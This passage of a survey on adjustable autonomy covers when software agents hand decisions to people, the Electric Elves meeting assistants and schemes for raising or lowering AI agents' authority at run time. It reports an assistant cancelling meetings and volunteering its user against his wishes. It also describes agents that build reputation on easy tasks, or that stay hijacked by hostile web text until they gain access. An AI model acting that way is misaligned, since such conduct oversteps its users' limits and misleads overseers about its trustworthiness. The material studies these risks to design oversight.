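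The planner always prefers a plan with zero probability of reaching a forbidden state, so it will reject an excellent plan with a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching one if any plan without that risk exists. If every plan carries some risk, the planner records only that a violation is possible. It therefore treats a 1% chance of a violation and a 90% chance as equally bad, and chooses between them on other grounds. A designer who cares about this difference would have to add the probability of a violation as a criterion.

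### Assumptions behind the numbers

The agent chooses the best strategy only if its inputs are right, especially the response rate. If the employee in the flight example took 20 minutes to answer on average, not five, waiting up to eight minutes would be worth 9.7 points, less than the 12 for deciding alone. The best limit would be two minutes, worth 12.4, while waiting indefinitely would be worth −60. A time limit therefore also reduces the loss when the agent overestimates how quickly people answer.

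The example also assumes a constant response rate, so the agent learns nothing from the length of the silence. Scerri and colleagues consider this a reasonable approximation for people moving around a changing environment. It is less reasonable for an employee who may be in a two-hour meeting with the phone off. Suppose that half the time the employee is at a desk and answers in five minutes on average, and half the time can't answer at all. A longer silence then makes it more likely that the employee is unreachable, so the best limit falls from eight minutes to just under three. A limit can then help even if the wait cost is linear. At half a point a minute, the agent should take control back after about four minutes.

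The general formulas cover such cases because P(t) can take any shape, but someone still has to work out that shape for a particular person, place and kind of question.

Decision quality is harder to measure than response time. A designer can record how long people take to answer, but often can't tell how good the rejected option would have been. In the meeting model, Scerri and colleagues assume that the user's answer is correct. If the user asks for a 15-minute delay, the agent assumes that the user will arrive at the new time, but people who are running late are often too optimistic about when they will arrive. If the employee's choice of flight were worth 14 points instead of 20, giving the employee eight minutes to answer would be worth 11.2 points, and the agent would do better to decide alone.

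The expected-utility formulas also leave out the disruption of interrupting someone, which is central to Horvitz and colleagues' calculation. In the flight example, asking gains 4 points, so the agent should not ask if the disruption to the employee outweighs that gain. The decision process includes a penalty for contacting the person, but the designer has to choose a value that reflects the disruption as well as the resources used in sending the message.

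Finally, the model treats each decision separately. If ten agents share a user and each calculates that the user will probably answer within five minutes, they may all be wrong, because, as Scerri and colleagues acknowledge, sending somebody many questions makes a prompt answer to any of them less likely. They also note that agents could save effort by anticipating one another. For example, if one assistant is about to postpone a meeting, another doesn't need to ask its user about the original time. *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004) applies transfer-of-control strategies to a large number of drones and a few people, where such competition for attention is hard to avoid. In this design, a mobile software agent carries the strategy around the group and either gets an answer from a person or makes the decision itself.

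## Tests of control transfer in the Electric Elves and after

Between June and December 2000, ten members of the research group used the Electric Elves heavily. Each user had an assistant, called Friday, that ran 24 hours a day. It could move meetings, volunteer its user to give a research presentation, order lunch and post the user's location on a web page. It contacted users through their workstations, mobile phones or handheld computers. Scerri and colleagues tried two methods of deciding when the assistants should ask their users, and the first failed.

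### The version that learned from its users

In the first version, the assistant learned when to ask. For each decision, it recorded roughly a dozen facts about the situation and asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. From the answers, a standard learning program built two decision trees, which are branching sequences of tests. The assistant used one to decide whether to hand the decision to the user, and the other to choose what to do if it acted alone. This kind of learning had worked in an earlier meeting scheduler, and the first tests were promising.

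But when the tree told the assistant to ask, it waited indefinitely for a reply (strategy H), while other people sat in the meeting room. The researchers therefore added a limit of five minutes, after which the assistant decided alone, or H(5)A. This helped, but continuous use led to several serious failures:

| What the assistant did | Strategy | What it failed to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled Tambe's meeting with the division director | A | How much harm a mistaken cancellation would do |
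| Cancelled the group's weekly research meeting | H(5)A | That its own decision might be worse than a longer wait |
| Delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time | DDDD… | The combined nuisance of all the delays |
| Volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give | H(5)A | That it could have gained more time for him to answer |

In two of these cases, the assistant had also generalised too far from a few examples.

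In the two H(5)A failures, the only decision the assistant could make after the time limit was a poor one. In the earlier flight example, where the agent's guess was worth 12 points, a five-minute limit was nearly the best strategy. If the guess were worth −20, as wrongly cancelling an important meeting might be, the same limit would be worth about 4 points, while waiting indefinitely would still be worth 15.

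The repeated delays had a different cause. The assistant applied a learned rule correctly each time, but it didn't plan ahead, so it never compared repeated delays with one longer delay. Scerri and colleagues think decision trees might in theory have learned to avoid such mistakes, but only from a very large amount of data. A group of ten people cancels too few meetings with its director to provide that much.

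### Seven months of meetings

The researchers replaced the trees with the Markov decision process described earlier, and none of these failures happened again. The assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings over the seven months, fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed or cancelled. For most users, the assistant acted alone in at least half of these cases, counting repeated delays of one meeting once. The remaining mistakes were usually small, such as handing a decision to the user a few minutes too early.

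These figures show that both the assistants and their users made decisions, as adjustable autonomy is meant to allow, but not whether the right party made each decision.

The assistants also ran auctions to choose presenters for research meetings. Each bid indicated whether a user was able and willing to present. An agent closed five of the seven auctions, and people decided the other two because of exceptional circumstances, such as a first-time visitor. The agent closed one auction with bids from only four of the nine users.

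Conditions varied so little between auctions that the researchers could replace the planner with three lines of code for the strategy HA. In a comparison on records of three auctions, the planner would have closed them with 25%, 14% and 29% of the available time left, and the simpler code with 26%, 20% and 23%. Elaborate planning is therefore more useful for meetings, where the user's location and role keep changing, than for a decision that changes little from one time to the next.

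### Predicted and actual strategies

Scerri and colleagues also compared the assistants' strategies with the strategies that scored highest under their expected-utility formulas. The table gives the scores for deciding alone (A), asking first (HA), and asking, buying time and then deciding (HDA). The final column gives the strategy the assistant's policy followed.

| Meeting and user's location | A | HA | HDA | Followed |
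|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, active user in the office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 | DDHDA |
| Small meeting, active user away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 | DDHA |
| Small meeting, active user at the meeting place | 14.8 | 39.2 | 39.1 | HA |
| Large meeting, passive user in the office | 14.6 | 30.74 | 30.65 | DDHA |
| Large meeting, passive user away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 | DDHA |
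| Large meeting, passive user at the meeting place | 14.5 | 25.1 | 23.5 | HA |

Apart from the delays at the start, each policy followed the highest-scoring strategy or one tied for it. Asking and waiting indefinitely scored −277 at best, and the assistants never did it.

Ignoring those delays is a large concession, because four of the six policies began with two of them. Scerri and colleagues explain that the assistants were gaining time to reduce their uncertainty, which the formulas leave out. The formulas and the planner also rest on similar assumptions about users and costs, so their agreement is good evidence that the software implemented the theory but weaker evidence that the theory suited the users.

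### Weaknesses of the trial

The system's builders were among its users. Tambe and Pynadath, two of the three researchers who wrote the paper, had assistants that caused three of the four failures, and Scerri and Tambe both won presenter auctions. Users who understand an assistant's weaknesses can work around them and may forgive mistakes that would make other people switch it off.

There was also no control group, and the two versions' failure rates can't be compared because Scerri and colleagues list the first version's failures without the number of decisions it made. The redesign changed several things at once. For instance, the infinite penalty for a fourth change to a meeting would have prevented the 50 delays even without a better planner. Because user feedback was subjective, the researchers could not determine whether the assistants' decisions were the best available.

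Other evidence suggests that people found the system useful. They sent very few emails to announce delays, and they ordered so many lunches through it that the owner of a local Subway restaurant talked about marketing to computers. Some also began coming to meetings a minute or two early, in case their assistant classed them as late and postponed the meeting. This saved their colleagues time, but it also means the assistants were changing the behaviour they were supposed to predict.

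Users were less happy about having their location posted on the web and about the security of the credit card numbers they used for lunch. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) later included privacy and office social norms among the project's lessons.

### Simulations with other people and costs

To test whether the need for strategies was specific to this office, Scerri and colleagues generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision makers. Each decision maker had a random response rate and decision quality. One member of each group was an agent that could answer instantly but made worse decisions than the others. The best strategy included more than one transfer of control in 70% of cases.

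The number of steps depended on how fast the penalty for waiting grew. When it grew slowly, the agent should usually give the decision to the best decision maker and leave it there, but when it grew fast, the agent should usually give that person a brief chance and then take control back. The best strategies varied most between these extremes, so the 70% figure depends on the range of penalties the researchers chose. They also made every penalty grow exponentially, which favours taking control back.

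In another set of simulations, the researchers changed the weights in the meeting planner and counted the states in which its policy was to ask the user. This number peaked when the penalty for changing the meeting was moderate. If the penalty was small, a mistake did little harm and the assistant could decide alone. If it was very large, the assistant could confidently leave the meeting as it was. The number of requests also peaked at a moderate penalty for keeping colleagues waiting. When that penalty was large, the assistant could not risk the user failing to reply, so it decided alone even though its decisions were poor.

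A designer therefore can't assume that an assistant should always ask more questions when the stakes are higher. But these are counts of entries in a policy table, and the assistant would reach some of those states much more often than others. Small changes to the weights made little difference at the values used in the office, but some weights changed the policy sharply at other values, especially the weight for the value of holding a meeting without the user.

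Constraints set by users simplified the planning. Combining ten constraints from all the users removed 1,180 of the planner's 2,760 states. In the remaining states, the average number of available actions fell from 3.3 to 2.5. The logarithm of the number of possible strategies fell by half, as it would if a million strategies were reduced to a thousand. Planning took 28% less time, and 53% less in an enlarged version with 4,400 states. But no single user was able or willing to supply ten constraints, and even all ten left the planner with many strategies to choose from.

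Scerri and colleagues also applied their model to an experiment in which another group gave remotely operated robots four levels of autonomy and measured how performance fell as the operator neglected them. Performance held up better in the more autonomous robots, and the model produced curves of a similar shape. This is a useful check against data from outside the office, but Scerri and colleagues chose the model's values for decision quality after the experiment and claim only a qualitative match.

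### When the answer doesn't fit the plan

The Electric Elves assistants treated any answer from a user as correct. But in disaster-response simulations, following human advice sometimes made a team of agents perform worse. *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) explains that a person may have a good view of the whole emergency but no accurate, up-to-date view of what each agent faces. A commander might send a fire engine to the largest fire without knowing that the road is blocked. The team therefore can't blindly accept or reject human input.

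In the same three researchers' 2009 paper on planning in continuous time, the team also plans for resolving such inconsistencies. Resolving them takes time, so when one arises, the team has to decide whether it is still worth resolving.

In the flight example, suppose the employee chooses the morning flight, but the agent knows that one colleague can't leave before noon. The employee's choice is worth only 8 points, and the agent's own choice is worth 12. If the employee and the agent spend four minutes sorting out the problem, they will find an option worth 20. The wait cost is still 0.1t², where t is the number of minutes since the agent first asked.

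| When the answer arrives | Accept it | Use the agent's choice | Resolve the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 5 | 5.5 | 9.5 | 11.9 |
| Minute 10 | −2 | 2 | 0.4 |

Resolving the disagreement is best before minute eight, and acting on the agent's own choice is best after that. A planner that divided time into ten-minute steps could easily miss this change. But the calculation doesn't determine whether the agent may overrule the employee. If the employee has reserved the decision for themselves, the agent can only report the problem.

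### Several agents waiting for one person

Scerri and colleagues left the problem of questions competing for a person's attention to later work. It has become a practical problem now that one person can run several agents at once, and some Anthropic employees have built tools to sort their agents' competing requests. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model a group of agents that each lack one piece of information. An agent can search old records for it, ask the person, or work on other parts of its task. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. An agent can keep searching after it asks, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

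In this model, an agent with other work may be right to ask sooner, because the person can answer while the work continues. In one case, a single extra unit of work raised the chance that the person would have to answer from 50% to 75%. The older formulas omit this benefit because they treat waiting only as a disadvantage.

The best order for answering questions also depends on all the questions waiting. Suppose an urgent question about a flight has a 75% chance of being answered from old emails, and a less urgent one about a hotel has a 10% chance. The employee should answer the flight question first, but only by a small margin, with an expected total penalty of 6.10 compared with 6.14 for starting with the hotel. If there is also a minor question that only the employee can answer, the employee should start with the hotel, for a penalty of 7.36 instead of 7.65. This is because the flight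 agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving the employee free for the minor question.

Wang and colleagues' method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other by sharing the same person, and uses these estimates to choose what every agent does next. They tested it on 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks. On average, its results were 0.07% worse than the best possible, compared with 30.9% for a rule of always asking and 43.1% for a rule of searching once before asking. Always asking was 6.3% worse than the best when the person was always available, but 60.1% worse when the person was available a quarter of the time. This supports the earlier finding that a fixed rule can fail badly when people are slow to answer.

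Much of the method's advantage over these rules comes from planning each task well, since it saved only 1.1% on average compared with a planner that planned each task without considering the others. In a separate set of simulations, this saving grew with the number of tasks, from 2.3% for four tasks to 12.1% for 48.

Wang and colleagues then had a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, make simulated purchases. Each agent had to choose the cheapest supplier that could deliver in time, but did not know the deadline. A scripted "human" supplied it when asked. The table gives the average cost of ten groups of four purchases in each setting.

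| Human available | Cost of a search | Wang and colleagues' method | Planner that ignores other tasks | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| A quarter of the time | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| A quarter of the time | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

Coordination between the agents mattered most when the human was rarely available and searching had a high cost. There, the method reduced costs by an average of 11.2% per group compared with the planner that ignored other tasks. Costs varied too much for ten groups alone to establish this saving, but it is close to the 9.4% the model predicts.

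The language model made no errors in extracting quotes, calculating costs or choosing suppliers, so the results differed only because of when the agents searched and asked. The task was also easier than real work, because the model made no such errors and the human always answered correctly. The study supports the older advice to consider how available the person is, but it doesn't test whether an agent should take a decision back and make it alone, because no agent could act on a guess.

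The method also needs reasonable estimates of the person's availability. When Wang and colleagues made it underestimate availability by 20 percentage points, its worst-case cost was 10.3% above the lowest possible, compared with 5.8% for the planner that ignored other tasks.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers how a system could learn its own reliability while questions queue for human experts. The system gets feedback on an answer only when it sends the case to an expert, so if it relies on its own answers too early, it stops collecting the evidence that could correct it. The proposed algorithm starts with a pessimistic estimate of the system's reliability and sends cases to experts more often while evidence is scarce, taking into account the delay that each case adds to the queue.

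### Checking partway through a task

An agent can also hand over control so that a person can check its work so far. If each step of a 30-step task has a 3% chance of going wrong, about 40% of runs will finish without an error. If the person checks only at the end, many steps may already depend on an early mistake, but checking after every step takes up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

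In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents that booked travel, processed invoices and did other multi-step tasks. Participants typically checked whether the result was right and, if it was wrong, found the error, corrected it and had the agent redo the steps that followed. The researchers used this pattern to calculate where to place checks to minimise the expected total time.

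They then had 48 people supervise agents and repair their mistakes in three kinds of task, both with these intermediate checks and with a check only at the end. The intermediate checks reduced the average completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. This supports planning several transfers of control in a long task. But the only alternative tested was a check at the end, so the study doesn't show that the calculated points are better than, say, a check every five steps. An agent that makes fewer mistakes would also need fewer checks.

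### Whether language models weigh the cost of asking

The Electric Elves planner asked less often when the penalty for contacting the user was high, because its designers had included that penalty in its calculations. A language model that decides for itself when to ask may not respond to such penalties in the same way. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) compared models on decisions such as loan approvals and content moderation, and found that some tended to pass decisions to a person while others tended to act. Replacing the model inside an agent could therefore change the agent's autonomy even if its instructions stayed the same.

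Models can respond sensibly to a description of the user. In *LHAW* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on tasks with missing information. Its instructions described the user either as sitting with it, waiting to answer questions, or as a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. With the executive, the model's overall pass rate was lower, at 56%, but each question improved the results more. This fits the older finding that an agent should save its questions for where they help most when the person's time is scarce.

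*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) tested seven models that could answer a question themselves or consult an expert, sometimes with points deducted for the wait. When the prompt gave the expected score from consulting the expert, adding a small deduction for waiting made all seven models ask for help more often, by between 0.7 and 12 percentage points. Replacing the waiting deduction with a fixed deduction of the same size also changed how often they asked.

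These results come from question answering, a narrower task than managing somebody's meetings, but they are a reason not to rely on a model to do the calculation just because the prompt contains the right numbers. In Wang and colleagues' purchasing study, a separate program decided when each agent should search, work or ask, and the language model only carried out the steps.

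## Raising and lowering authority on run-time evidence

An authority level is one step on an ordered scale of how much an agent may do without approval. A company can raise or lower an agent's level as it learns more about the agent. It might let a booking agent pay without approval after a month of good bookings, then require approval again when the agent starts choosing the wrong airports. Changing the level affects every later decision it covers, whereas a transfer of control moves one decision and leaves the agent's general limits unchanged.

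The main argument for adjusting an agent's authority during a task is that its reliability can change faster than its permissions. *SoK* (2025), a survey of security for agents built on language models, traces several kinds of attack to this mismatch. An agent that has just read a web page containing hostile instructions may be less trustworthy than it was a minute earlier, but it can still make purchases with the company card.

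### Two scales of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by what the user does:

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | In the Vienna trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when the user asks | Compares two fares that the employee has found |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time | Looks for flights while the employee picks a hotel |
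| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, and asks for advice and preferences | Asks whether a central hotel matters more than a late flight |
| 4 | Approver | Contacts the user only about obstacles and consequential actions | Chooses the flight and hotel, then asks for approval to pay |
| 5 | Observer | Works alone, and the user can only watch or shut it off | Books everything and leaves a log |

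"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" treats an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from what the agent is able to do. It also proposes "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. If the developer gave the agent a new payment tool, they would need to renew the certificate.

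Feng and colleagues propose determining an agent's autonomy level by having it attempt a set of tasks alone, then gradually adding help from a user until it succeeds often enough. This method partly measures ability, which they wanted to keep separate from autonomy.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, use two scales, one for each. The authors work at ExxonMobil, and their framework extends the company's existing process for reviewing AI projects. Capability runs from C1, such as a pattern-recognition model, to C5, a system that could run a whole operation. Allowed autonomy also has five levels:

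- **A1:** The agent does a small task when a person calls on it.
- **A2:** The agent recommends actions, and people carry them out.
- **A3:** The agent acts under supervision, with approval, a way to reverse its actions or some other safeguard.
- **A4:** The agent pursues a goal within fixed constraints, and nobody approves the individual steps.
- **A5:** The agent runs operations under policies that people set beforehand.

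A system's capability determines the highest level it can be given, so a C4 system can have at most A4. Reviewers then consider how much harm the system could do, whether people could reverse its actions, and who would be accountable. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

ExxonMobil keeps two deployed systems one level below their ceilings. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable of A4 but is set to A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers work through about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is capable of A3 but may only give advice (A2), because nobody can undo the installation of wrongly sized equipment down a well. Zheng and colleagues describe these decisions as evidence that the framework manages risk effectively. The decisions show that reviewers can apply the framework,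 but not that the lower levels prevented any harm.

The company can later raise or lower the allowed level without reassessing capability. This framework leaves that decision to people and has no formula for when to make it.

### What a single scale hides

If one agent may spend up to 500 euros but needs approval for each payment, and another may spend 100 euros without asking, neither clearly has more authority. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) therefore represents authority as separate limits on things such as actions, amounts, approvals and delegation. One set of limits is larger than another only if it is at least as permissive in every respect and more permissive in at least one, so many pairs cannot be ranked.

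A scale also combines several changes in one step. In Zheng and colleagues' framework, going from A3 to A4 ends step-by-step supervision, widens the scope of the work and allows irreversible actions, so there is no level for a company that wants just one of these changes.

A single level of autonomy also suits an agent poorly if it does some jobs better than others. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a design for running business agents, gives each skill its own level. On the same call, a sales agent can have full autonomy to judge whether a customer is a serious prospect and much less to negotiate the contract. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) sort individual actions into three tiers: autonomous, advisory and prohibited. In their example, an agent that coordinates hospital discharges may compare medication lists on its own and draft discharge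 instructions for a clinician to approve, but it may never sign a discharge order. They illustrate the scheme with worked examples but have not yet tested it on real systems.

A higher autonomy level also does not always add much risk. Feng and colleagues point out that a level 4 agent that could earn money by itself after one simple approval would be about as risky as a level 5 agent that needed no approval.

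### A rule for moving between levels

None of these scales includes a formula for when to move an agent up or down. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, study a precise rule for this, the Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy. At regular intervals, it combines three readings between 0 and 1 into a score:

score = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

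The score corresponds to one of six levels. The levels are abstract, and Shihab and colleagues attach no permissions to them, so the last column below is an invented example:

| Level | Score | What a company might allow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 0.20 | Nothing |
| 1 | 0.20 to below 0.35 | Searching for flights and rooms |
| 2 | 0.35 to below 0.50 | Putting refundable bookings on hold |
| 3 | 0.50 to below 0.65 | Paying up to 100 euros |
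| 4 | 0.65 to below 0.80 | Paying up to 500 euros |
| 5 | 0.80 or more | Paying any amount within the trip's budget |

An agent starts at the level that matches its first score. After that, the policy applies these steps in order at each interval:

1. If the score has fallen by more than 0.10 since the previous interval, the agent drops at once to the level that matches the new score, unless it is already at or below that level.
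2. Otherwise, if the score is at least 0.05 above the top of the agent's current band, this counts as one good reading. After three good readings in a row, the agent goes up one level and the count starts again.
3. Otherwise, the level stays the same and the count returns to zero.

Suppose a booking agent starts with trust of 0.70, stability of 0.75 and risk of 0.20. Its score is 0.35 + 0.225 − 0.04 = 0.535, which gives it level 3. The booking site then begins returning strange results. Trust falls to 0.40, stability falls to 0.60 and risk rises to 0.70, so the new score is 0.20 + 0.18 − 0.14 = 0.24. Because the score has fallen by 0.295, which is more than 0.10, the agent drops immediately to level 1. In this example, it can still search at that level but can no longer pay.

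The agent regains authority more slowly than it loses it. It needs three readings in a row of at least 0.40 to reach level 2, and then three of at least 0.55 to reach level 3. If the site recovers and the score returns to 0.535, the agent goes up to level 2 and stays there, although it held level 3 at the same score before the trouble. An agent that never had the trouble would still be at level 3. The level therefore partly reflects an agent's history, so a person who sees only the level can't infer the agent's present condition. In an earlier study that Shihab and colleagues summarise, agents in identical conditions ended up as many as three levels apart.

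No agent can reach level 5, because promotion requires a score of 0.85 and the formula's highest possible score is 0.80. Trust and stability can also outweigh risk. An agent with perfect trust and stability scores 0.60 even at maximum risk, which qualifies it for level 3. The researchers chose the weights and thresholds themselves rather than fitting them to data.

### Sudden trouble in a simulation

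Shihab and colleagues tested the policy on 100 simulated sequences of readings, each 100 intervals long. Conditions were normal for the first 40 intervals, then trust and stability dropped and risk rose, all at once. From interval 60, risk fell and trust and stability gradually recovered. They mainly compared the policy with a symmetric rule, which required three consecutive readings for a demotion as well as a promotion and moved one level at a time.

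The policy cut the agent's level in the interval when the trouble began, and the symmetric rule did so two intervals later. Once recovery began, the policy took an average of 10.7 intervals to make the first promotion, 37.5% sooner than the symmetric rule, which took 17.1.

This second result is less impressive than it looks, because it measures the time until the agent's first promotion rather than its return to its old level. Both rules promote agents in the same way, so the difference comes from how far each rule demotes them. Suppose the score falls from 0.535 to 0.32. The policy puts the agent at level 1, where a promotion requires readings of 0.40. The symmetric rule lowers it only to level 2, because a further demotion requires readings below 0.30, and its next promotion requires 0.55. The agent that lost more authority therefore gets its first promotion sooner. In the 99 sequences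 where the researchers could compare first promotions, the policy's came earlier in 34 and at the same time in 65.

A larger share of the policy's promotions during recovery also came while trust was below 0.60, an average of 55.5% compared with 48.0%. This is a disadvantage if low trust means the agent is not ready, but the researchers chose 0.60 for the comparison and have no evidence that it marks a real danger.

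They also tried using one reading instead of the combined score. A version based only on risk gave the first promotion after just 2.3 intervals of recovery, but about 24% of its promotions came during the trouble because the simulated risk reading fluctuated and sometimes looked good by chance.

### Why the rule misses a slow decline

In a further experiment, the researchers spread the same total decline over several intervals. The table shows the average number of intervals, out of the 20 troubled ones, in which the agent had a higher authority level than its score justified.

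| Length of the decline | Trust-Responsive policy | Symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 interval | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 |
| 10 intervals | 18.2 | 10.3 |
| 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 |

The policy's figure is lower for the 20-interval decline only because the score takes longer to fall below the agent's level. The policy never lowered an agent's level when the decline lasted 10 or 20 intervals. When the decline lasted 5, it lowered an agent's level in 4 of the 100 sequences, and each of those 4 still contained one drop of more than 0.10.

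The rule causes this failure because only its first step can lower a level, and that step compares each score only with the one just before it. Suppose the booking agent's score falls from 0.535 to 0.24 over three intervals, in equal drops of about 0.098. No drop exceeds 0.10, so the agent keeps level 3 with a score that justifies level 1. It would keep level 3 even if the score continued to fall slowly to zero.

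Checking more often would make slow declines harder to catch, because the same decline would be spread over smaller steps. A lower threshold would catch some slow declines, but it would also react to more ordinary variation in the readings and still miss even slower declines. A better solution is to compare the score with the range for the agent's current level, as the symmetric rule does. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a check like this while keeping the immediate response to a sharp drop, but they have not tested the combination.

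The simulation involved no real agent or tasks, and a program generated the readings for trust, stability and risk. "Excess authority" means a level above the one that the policy's own score recommends, so this measure would not detect a score that overestimated an agent's trustworthiness. The levels also have no permissions attached, so 18 intervals of excess authority could mean 18 unauthorised payments or a few unnecessary searches.

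### When good evidence no longer applies

Shajari's system distinguishes between whether the evidence that justified an agent's authority is valid and whether it applies to the present situation. Suppose a travel company tested its agent on hundreds of ordinary bookings. During an airport strike, the test results are still valid, but they don't show how well the agent handles mass cancellations. The company could therefore reduce the agent's authority even though the agent hasn't changed or made a mistake.

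Shajari tested this with a prototype trading agent connected to a simulated stockbroker. The agent could place live orders of up to $10,000, below a fixed ceiling of $30,000. When the market moved into conditions that the earlier evaluation had not covered, the system withdrew live trading. The agent could then only propose practice orders of up to $1,000, which a person had to approve. It regained its previous authority when the market returned to its earlier conditions.

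In another test, a company with more tolerance for risk had the same evidence but a different policy, under which the agent could still trade live up to $5,000. The right level of authority therefore depends on how much risk someone decides to accept, as well as on the evidence.

The system numbers each version of an agent's authority and attaches that number to every approved action. When the prototype presented an order that it had approved before a reduction in authority, the system rejected the order before it reached the broker because the number was out of date. In the Vienna trip, the same check could stop a payment that the agent had queued just before the budget cut. Changing a dashboard's colour theme, which had no bearing on the evidence, left the agent's authority and pending orders intact.

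These were controlled tests of whether the software follows its rules, so they don't show that it reduces losses or works outside trading. The prototype regained authority it had previously held, but Shajari did not test whether an agent could earn more authority gradually. The method also depends on someone listing the conditions under which the evidence applies. A fixed limit, such as "volatility below 30%", detects slow changes as well as sudden ones, but the method misses changes in any condition that nobody listed.

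### Automatic withdrawal and requests for more autonomy

The framework by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind also makes permissions depend on risk. An agent with a good reputation could have standing permission for routine, reversible work. For high-stakes work, it would get access only when needed and only for as long as the task lasts, with a person's approval where appropriate. An agent that delegates part of its task could pass on only the permissions that part requires.

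They also propose "meta-permissions", which govern what permissions an agent may grant to others. An agent may be good at booking hotels but a poor judge of which other programs should have access to a company card. It might therefore be allowed to use the card but need an outside check before sharing it.

In the framework that Tomašev and colleagues propose, an agent keeps its permissions only while it meets the required standard of trust. If its reputation falls suddenly or a monitoring system detects suspicious behaviour, the framework withdraws its access and that of every agent further down the chain. The continuing standard is needed as well, because responding only to sudden falls would repeat the weakness of the Trust-Responsive policy. Tomašev and colleagues report no experiments.

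Other designers treat promotion more cautiously than demotion. In *The Agentic Company OS*, only a person can raise a skill's level, though a program can lower it after a serious decline in performance. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) require both evidence and a person's authorization for a promotion. They count how often people had to correct the agent in each batch of work. This correction rate must be below a set limit and lower than it was three batches earlier. Read literally, the second condition means that an agent that never needed correcting could never be promoted, because its rate can't fall below zero. Waiving the condition when the rate is already very low would avoid this.

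Weber and Taneja note that a low correction rate can also mean reviewers have stopped checking carefully, and they recommend planting occasional test cases to find out. Their pilot measured the quality of the agent's written advice, as scored by another AI model, and did not test the promotion rule.

An agent could also ask for more autonomy. Biswas, Bhatt and Vaidhyanathan (2026), in *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE*, imagine a customer-support agent handling a refund that fits none of the company's rules. It requests temporary permission to decide the case and explains its reasoning, and a supervisor approves, rejects or modifies the request. If similar cases go well, the company can widen the agent's limits permanently.

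Under this scheme, the supervisor judges a specific case, which is easier than deciding in advance how far to trust the agent. But it works only if the supervisor is available and has the authority to grant the request. The supervisor also relies on an explanation from the agent requesting permission, and Anthropic withholds that kind of material from Claude Code's classifier. Biswas and colleagues have not tested their scheme.

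### A good record on easy tasks

Suppose an agent has booked 198 simple trips and two complicated ones, all without a mistake. With 95% confidence, its error rate on simple trips is at most about 1.5%. The two successes are much weaker evidence about complicated trips, because an agent that got three-quarters of them wrong would still have about a 6% chance of getting two right in a row. A company that relied on the overall record of 200 successes might therefore give the agent authority over a kind of trip it usually gets wrong.

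Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could deliberately build up its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. They suggest replacing a single reputation score with a set of credentials, each signed by another party and covering a particular kind of work. A credential for booking domestic flights would then not help qualify an agent to arrange a trip through five countries.

Giving each skill its own level has a similar effect. *Soei* (2026), a framework for recording and checking the work of programming agents, proposes granting authority separately for each class of task. The agent has to pass a set of tests for that class and automatically loses the level if, for example, a model upgrade worsens its results. This helps only if the classes are narrow enough. "Booking flights" could include a direct flight to Vienna and a trip with four connections, and a good record might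 again consist mostly of the easier cases.

Narrow classes create another difficulty, because the agent needs experience of hard tasks before it can earn authority over them. Weber and Taneja have it practise under review. It starts by only observing, then produces drafts that a person checks before anything happens, and acts alone only after a further promotion. The company can learn how the agent handles complicated trips without letting it pay for one. This takes a lot of a reviewer's time, especially if hard cases are rare, and it is better evidence of how good the agent's plans are than of how the agent would behave with a working company card.

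Some actions are serious enough that an agent should not gain authority over them through good performance. *The Agentic Company OS* keeps legal commitments, large refunds and hiring decisions under human control however well an agent performs elsewhere. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, make this a general requirement. A system may give an agent more authority for good performance, but only up to a ceiling that no performance can raise. They point out that the evidence for a promotion, such as test results and error rates, often comes from the same session that benefits from it. An agent hijacked by hostile text could therefore produce good results until it had the access it needed.

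In their model, the user sets a ceiling B, which contains every effect the agent may ever have under that grant. The agent's current authority, P, can shrink freely and can grow if the evidence meets conditions the user set in advance, but it always stays within B. For the Vienna trip, B might allow refundable bookings up to 400 euros. The agent could start with a limit of 100 euros and have it raised to 400, but it could never gain permission to buy a non-refundable seat.

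The user also lists the changes to the agent or its situation after which the grant remains valid. If the agent switches to a model that the list doesn't cover, the system suspends the grant, even if the agent's next action would be well below the ceiling. Moving to a new phase of the task can also suspend the grant, because an agent that goes from comparing flights to paying for them can do more harm, even though the agent itself is the same.

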